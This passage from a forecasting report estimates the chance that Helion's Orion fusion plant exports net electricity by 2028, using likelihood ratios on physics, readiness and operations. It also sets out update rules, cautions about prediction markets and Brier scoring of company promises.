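Slow fundraising could explain the first few misses, but it is a poor excuse for the later ones because Helion has raised about $1.5 billion. If unfinished goals are counted as delays that are still growing, the slip factor is at least 4 for the 2014 promise, at least 1.7 for the 2021 promise and at least 3.2 for the July 2025 promise. Their geometric mean is at least 2.8. Because all three promises concern much the same machine, they amount to fewer than three independent delays.

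### Can this kind of machine make net electricity?

The forecast's first link is about physics. Helion's main argument is that its machine needs much less fusion than its rivals because it gets most of its electricity back. Let η be the share of the energy put into a pulse that returns to the capacitors, and c the share of the fusion energy that becomes electricity. The pulse breaks even when:

fusion energy ÷ energy put in = (1 − η) ÷ c

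Each Polaris pulse can use about 50 megajoules (MJ). Helion claims that η can exceed 95%, and it estimates from its models that c is above 85%. At 95% and 85%, a pulse breaks even when fusion releases 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 6%, of the energy put in, which is about 3 MJ. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* likewise argues that at 95% recovery a machine can produce net electricity even if fusion releases less energy than the heating used.

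If η is only 80%, the requirement rises to 12 MJ. The requirement also depends on the fuel. When deuterium fuses with tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, about four-fifths of the energy leaves with neutrons, which the coils can't capture. That cuts c to about 17%, and even with 95% recovery the pulse would need 15 MJ. Helion therefore wants to move to deuterium and helium-3, which release most of their energy in charged particles but are harder to fuse.

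So the most valuable number Helion could publish is η with plasma in the machine. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of May 2025, Helion gave the 95% figure for tests "without plasma present" and acknowledged that it had released no energy-recovery results with plasma.

The nearest record in this report for setting a starting probability is Kott and Perconti's, in which forecasts of weapons, vehicles and other physical technology scored 65% after 20 years or more. That score measures whether anyone got the technology to work by any method. If we guess that two in five of those successes used the method that a particular leading company had backed, the starting probability for Helion's method is 0.65 × 0.4, or about 25%.

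Polaris's results raise that estimate a little. Helion (2026) announced in February that Polaris had reached 150 million °C and had become the first privately developed machine to achieve measurable deuterium-tritium fusion. About 100 million °C is the usual minimum for commercial fusion, though deuterium and helium-3 need about 200 million. A machine that will never make net electricity could still reach these temperatures, because the dispute is about how long the plasma holds its heat and how much energy the machine recovers. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 seems fair.

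The critics are unusually well informed. John Slough, a co-founder who has since split with the company, spent decades working on FRCs. In Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, he argues that colliding the rings so fast and compressing them makes the plasma unstable, and that it loses its magnetic field before enough fusion happens. Kirtley replies that Slough uses "dated" one-dimensional models and that many instabilities don't have time to grow in such a short pulse.

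Karl Lackner of Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics disputes a different assumption, that the nuclei in Helion's plasma would stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion's case for helium-3, set out in *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas* (Kirtley and Milroy, 2023), relies on this assumption. Lackner's group calculates that collisions would transfer heat from the nuclei to the electrons and make the requirements "much more demanding". Helion replies that the pulse ends before this heat transfer matters.

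A third objection concerns confinement time, or how long the plasma holds its heat. *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026) calculates that a reactor of this type needs a confinement time of more than 10 milliseconds at magnetic fields below 25 tesla. Helion has reported plasmas that lasted more than one millisecond. A plasma's lifetime isn't the same as its confinement time, but the comparison suggests that Helion is still far from what this fuel requires.

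Some of the evidence favours Helion. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025), a study done for Helion's programme, extrapolates from earlier experiments to an energy gain of about 2 for one such plasma. It also describes controlling large-scale instabilities as a primary challenge, which is roughly what Slough and Kirtley disagree about.

The three objections concern different assumptions, so they overlap less than objections from ten metallurgists who all cite one paper. But Helion has specifically answered each main criticism, and the critics haven't seen its unpublished data. A ratio of 0.5 allows for both the objections and these points in Helion's favor. It would be lower if Helion had answered only that the critics lacked the details.

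Scientific American's June 2026 issue reported that no published results confirmed net power from Polaris. Suppose 40% of methods that will eventually work would have shown net electricity at a comparable stage, and that Helion would have published such a result. The lack of a published result then has a likelihood ratio of 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. The base rate doesn't already account for this, because Helion publishes much less than its competitors do.

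Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* explains why the company no longer calls Polaris a net electricity machine. The term "wasn't as clear as we intended", and the goal is now to convert a portion of the fusion energy into electricity. "Net" can indeed be unclear. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment that counted as a "net energy gain" because its 3.15 MJ of fusion energy exceeded the laser energy that reached the fuel target, although the lasers consumed about 422 MJ of electricity. But Helion could have defined "net" as more energy in the capacitors after the pulse than before it. It chose an easier goal instead, which suggests that Polaris was not about to meet the original one. The silence suggests the same thing, so the forecaster should count the silence and the change of goal together,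 with the single ratio of 0.6.

Odds of 1 to 3, multiplied by 1.5, 0.5 and 0.6, give 0.15, which is a probability of 13%.

### Will Orion be ready by the autumn of 2028?

The next link is the probability that, if the physics works, Helion will have a suitable machine installed and connected by the end of September 2028, leaving three months to get it running. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 29% of preannounced products were on time. Those were mostly ordinary computer and telecommunications products, so 29% is a generous estimate for a first fusion plant.

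Construction has gone reasonably well. Helion passed Washington State's environmental review and started work on the site in 2025, then began the generator building in 2026, according to Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant*. In June 2026 Helion (2026) announced two licences from the state's Department of Health, one for radioactive materials and one for air emissions. The department examined safety, staff and facilities, but didn't certify that the machine would make electricity.

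The machine is further behind. In February, *Sam Altman's fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026) reported that Helion was not yet assembling Orion's reactor, which still needed design work. Helion has also been building a test machine about 8 feet long to study how plasma rings form and merge. GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* explains that the company must settle such questions before it can finalize the design, and that this leaves roughly two years to use the answers. Forming and merging the rings is the first stage of the pulse, and studying it so late suggests that something in the earlier results surprised the engineers.

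Helion has enough money to keep going. It raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*), and the round had grown to $500 million by mid-September. Even a small chance of a very large payoff later could justify that valuation, so it does not show that investors expect success in 2028.

The open design questions get a ratio of 0.5. Helion's record gets 0.6, because its delays are longer than the ordinary lateness that the 29% already covers. The licences, buildings, money and contract penalties together get 2. Combined, these ratios lower the forecast from 29% to 20%.

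### Will it send out net electricity before the year ends?

A finished machine could still spend its first months in testing. Helion's Polaris started running in 2024, and two years later the company had not published a demonstration of electricity from it. No record of new fusion plants exists, so 50% is only a starting guess.

The September reports mainly concern this link. In May 2025 Helion's website said the plant should start producing electricity by 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had removed that statement and now promised to "begin initial operations in 2028", without defining initial operations. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that the Microsoft contract requires Orion to be on the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that requires Orion to supply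 any electricity.

The 2023 announcement had always allowed a year of ramp-up, so the most quoted statement from Siebens's talk, that Orion would "in no universe" reach 50 megawatts in 2028, is less of a change to the plan than it sounds. The change from "producing electricity" to "initial operations" matters more, as does the new date for full power, the end of 2030, which Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) reported in November.

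Suppose 30% of companies that will export electricity on time would loosen their wording like this two years ahead, compared with 75% of those that won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.75, or 0.4. The website, the talk and the November interview all reflect one change of schedule, so the ratio applies to the odds only once, and the chance of exporting on time falls from 50% to 29%.

### The result in December 2026

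Here are the inputs. All of them are judgements, including those that started from a published record.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics: starting probability | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Polaris's temperature and fuel results | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Physicists' objections, after Helion's replies | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| No published net electricity | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| **Physics works** | **4%** | **13%** | **34%** |
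| Readiness: starting probability | 20% | 29% | 45% |
| Open design questions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Helion's record on dates | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Licences, construction, money and penalties | 1.7 | 2 | 2.3 |
| **Orion ready by September 2028** | **8%** | **20%** | **44%** |
| Net export in three months: starting probability | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Loosened wording | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Net export by 31 December 2028** | **12%** | **29%** | **58%** |

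Multiplying the central inputs gives 0.13 × 0.20 × 0.29, or about 0.8%. The low inputs give 0.04% and the high ones give 9%, but a forecaster is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about all three links. If the errors in the links are independent, combining them on the log scale gives a more useful range of about 0.1% to 3%.

The number to announce is slightly higher than 0.8%. The high inputs are further above the central ones than the low inputs are below them, so the average chance for each link is above its central value. With a weight of one half on the central value and one quarter each on the low and high values, the average chances for the links are 16%, 23% and 32%, which multiply to 1.2%.

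The starting probability for the physics affects the forecast most when we change one input at a time. Raising it from 15% to 40%, with every other input at its central value, raises the forecast from 0.4% to 1.3%. This probability is also one of the inputs with the least evidence behind it, because it depends on the guess of two in five.

The slip factor offers a rough check on the chain's answer. If Helion's typical slip factor is 3, with the spread of 0.66 used for Larkfield's founder, a product that eventually arrives has about a 5% chance of being on time. Multiplying that by the 16% chance that the physics works gives 0.8%. This suggests that the chain's answer isn't far too low, although the check isn't independent because both methods use the same 16%.

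### Whether the approach works by 2040

A 1% forecast for 2028 should not sound like a judgment of Helion's technology. A separate question is whether, by 31 December 2040, anyone will have run a machine of this kind that produces more electricity than it uses over 24 hours, as confirmed by an outside laboratory.

Even if the physics works, somebody still has to pay for the machine and finish it. The chance of that by 2040 might be 50%, 70% or 86%, which averages 69% with the same weights. Multiplying this by the 16% chance that the physics works gives an 11% chance of a finished, working machine by 2040. The low inputs give 2% and the high inputs give 29%. Helion's newer target is full power by the end of 2030. If the chance of meeting it is one in eight when the physics works, the overall chance is 2%.

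Other physicists are more hopeful about fusion than the 11% forecast, but they are predicting a different event. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times he was "confident" that a pilot facility could produce net electricity by the late 2030s, with a commercial reactor more likely around mid-century. Troy Carter, who directs the Fusion Energy Division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thinks a pilot plant is feasible in the 2030s. Neither forecast requires Helion's method to work. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a better-funded rival, uses the more traditional doughnut-shaped magnetic design and plans a power plant for the early 2030s. Its success would show that fusion can power a grid but would hardly change the forecast for FRCs.

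### Rules for changing the forecast

Forecasters who decide what a result means after seeing it tend to find that it supports what they already thought. They can reduce this bias by writing down, before the result arrives, how each possible outcome would change their forecast.

Polaris offers the most useful test before 2028. Helion plans to measure the energy in its capacitors before and after each pulse and show that some of the difference came from fusion. The measurement has to be very precise. A capacitor's energy depends on the square of its voltage, so a 0.1% error in the voltage of a 50 MJ bank produces an energy error of about 0.1 MJ, which could hide a small contribution from fusion. The rule should therefore require an outside laboratory to check the data and the margin of error.

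Suppose that such a laboratory has a 60% chance of confirming some electricity from fusion by the end of 2027 if the physics works, and a 30% chance if it doesn't, since a machine that can never break even might still convert a little fusion energy into electricity. Confirmation would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.30, or 2, and would raise the probability that the physics works from 16% to 28%. If the date passes without confirmation, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.70, or 0.57, and the probability falls from 16% to 10%.

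The forecaster can't choose those two ratios separately. The overall chance of confirmation is 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.30, or about 35%, so the weighted average of the two possible future forecasts is 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 10%, or about 16%, which matches today's forecast. If the two differ, one of the rules for revising the forecast is wrong. People often make this mistake by planning a big increase for good news and no decrease if it doesn't come.

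The test result also affects the schedule forecast. If Helion would have passed this test in 90% of the cases where a workable Orion is ready on time, a confirmation raises the probability of the readiness link from 23% to about 35%, and the lack of one lowers it to 6%. The other rows use ratios estimated by judgment in the same way.

| What happens | Net export by end of 2028 | Approach works by 2040 |
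|---|---|---|
| Forecast in December 2026 | 1.2% | 11% |
| By the end of 2027, an outside laboratory confirms some electricity from fusion in Polaris | 3% | 19% |
| By the end of 2027, nobody has confirmed any | 0.2% | 7% |
| By the end of 2027, an outside laboratory confirms net electricity from Polaris | 10% | 62% |
| Outside physicists publish measurements showing that the nuclei stay hot for long enough | 2.4% | 22% |
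| Inspectors or customers confirm that Orion's reactor is fully assembled by the end of 2027 | 2.4% | 11% |
| Helion moves "initial operations" past 2028 | Below 0.1% | 9% |
| Helion or Microsoft loosens the definition of success again | 0.7% | 11% |

Each row starts from the December forecast. If the events in two rows both happen, the forecaster should apply both ratios only if the second event adds new evidence. For example, if net electricity is confirmed, the forecaster should use that row's ratio instead of the ratio for some electricity.

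In the last row, the question stays open on its original terms. If Helion announces in 2028 that a single test pulse counts as initial operations, the announcement lowers the forecast. The exact ratio depends on when the company changes the goal and whether it explains why. The ratio should be closer to 1 if the company tightens its definition or publishes the bad result that led to the change.

The table doesn't include another funding round, a new record temperature or another confident interview. Helion could produce any of these whether or not Orion will work on time, so each should change the forecast very little.

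### Comparing the forecast with a market price

Public prediction markets and forecasting platforms can help the forecaster notice something they missed. The forecaster should read a question's resolution criteria before changing 1.2% to match its probability. A question that resolves yes when Helion announces initial operations could reasonably be at 35% without conflicting with 1.2% for net electricity.

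Prices for unlikely events far in the future also tend to be too high. Someone who thinks Orion has no chance can sell a contract that pays $1 if it succeeds, but has to put up the rest of the $1 and leave it there until the end of 2028. If a savings account pays 4% a year, $1 in two years is worth about 92.5 cents today, so at any price below 7.5 cents the seller would earn more from the savings account. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, a price of 7 cents may mean only that people who doubt Orion don't want to lock up their money for two years. Platforms that use points instead of money avoid this problem, but their users have less to lose from careless forecasts.

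Markets on unreleased products are also open to insider trading, meaning trades based on confidential information. An employee who knows that a finished software product will come out on Thursday may buy contracts on Wednesday. This is unfair to the other traders and may break the law or the employer's rules, but it can make the price more accurate. How much it improves accuracy depends on what an insider could know. Helion's staff know whether Polaris has already recovered electricity from fusion, so a price for that milestone could reflect private knowledge. But they can't know whether Orion will export electricity in 2028, because that depends on a machine they haven't finished.

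A sudden price change in a prediction market is hard for outsiders to interpret. Suppose a market gives Larkfield a 10% chance of launching on time, and one night buyers push the price to 40% without any news. If such jumps precede 20% of on-time launches and 4% of missed launch dates, the likelihood ratio is 5 and the forecast should rise to 36%. But if the market is small enough for $5,000 to move the price, an investor in Larkfield might spend that much before the spring fundraising. If such manipulation means that jumps precede 15% of missed dates, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the forecast should rise only to 13%.

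When a prediction market's price jumps, it helps to check how much money moved it, whether the new price lasted, and whether the same accounts had bought before earlier announcements. If a leak later explains the jump, the two count as one piece of evidence. Google's internal prediction markets also had both informed traders and people who wanted their own projects to look good, but Google could see who was trading.

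### Scoring a small set of company promises

Six promises from this report have now come due and can show how scoring works:

| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Polaris makes net electricity by the end of 2024 | 0 |
| Polaris makes any electricity from fusion in 2025 | 0 |
| Customers receive motorcycles with Donut Lab's battery by 31 March 2026 | 0 |
| An outside laboratory measures at least 400 Wh/kg in a Donut Lab cell in 2026 | 1 |
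| OpenAI has a research intern by September 2026, by its own definition | 1 |
| OpenAI's model meets Epoch's employee standard in autumn 2026 | 0 |

The two Polaris promises resolve as no because nobody published the result, and the last row uses a standard that OpenAI never accepted.

The outcomes of these promises are already known, so hindsight could easily bias any case-by-case forecasts written now. Fixed rules are less open to that bias. Someone who believed the companies and said 90% every time would have a Brier score of 0.54. Someone who dismissed every promise and said 2% would score 0.32. Using the 38% success rate that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts of up to ten years gives 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

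One different result would have changed that ranking. If Donut Lab's cell had fallen short, the person who said 2% every time would have won with a score of 0.16, against 0.18 for the 38% rule. The six promises also can't show how often companies deliver, because they come from companies that attracted attention and aren't all independent. Two concern the same OpenAI goal, and two concern the same Helion machine.

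The Helion forecast for 2028 will be a poor test of skill for another reason. If Orion exports no net electricity that year, a forecaster who said 1% will score 0.0001 and one who said 3% will score 0.0009, a difference too small to matter. The 35% forecast that an outside laboratory will confirm some electricity from Polaris by the end of 2027 will be more informative. It comes due a year earlier, and Helion's supporters and critics will probably disagree about it by much more than two percentage points.
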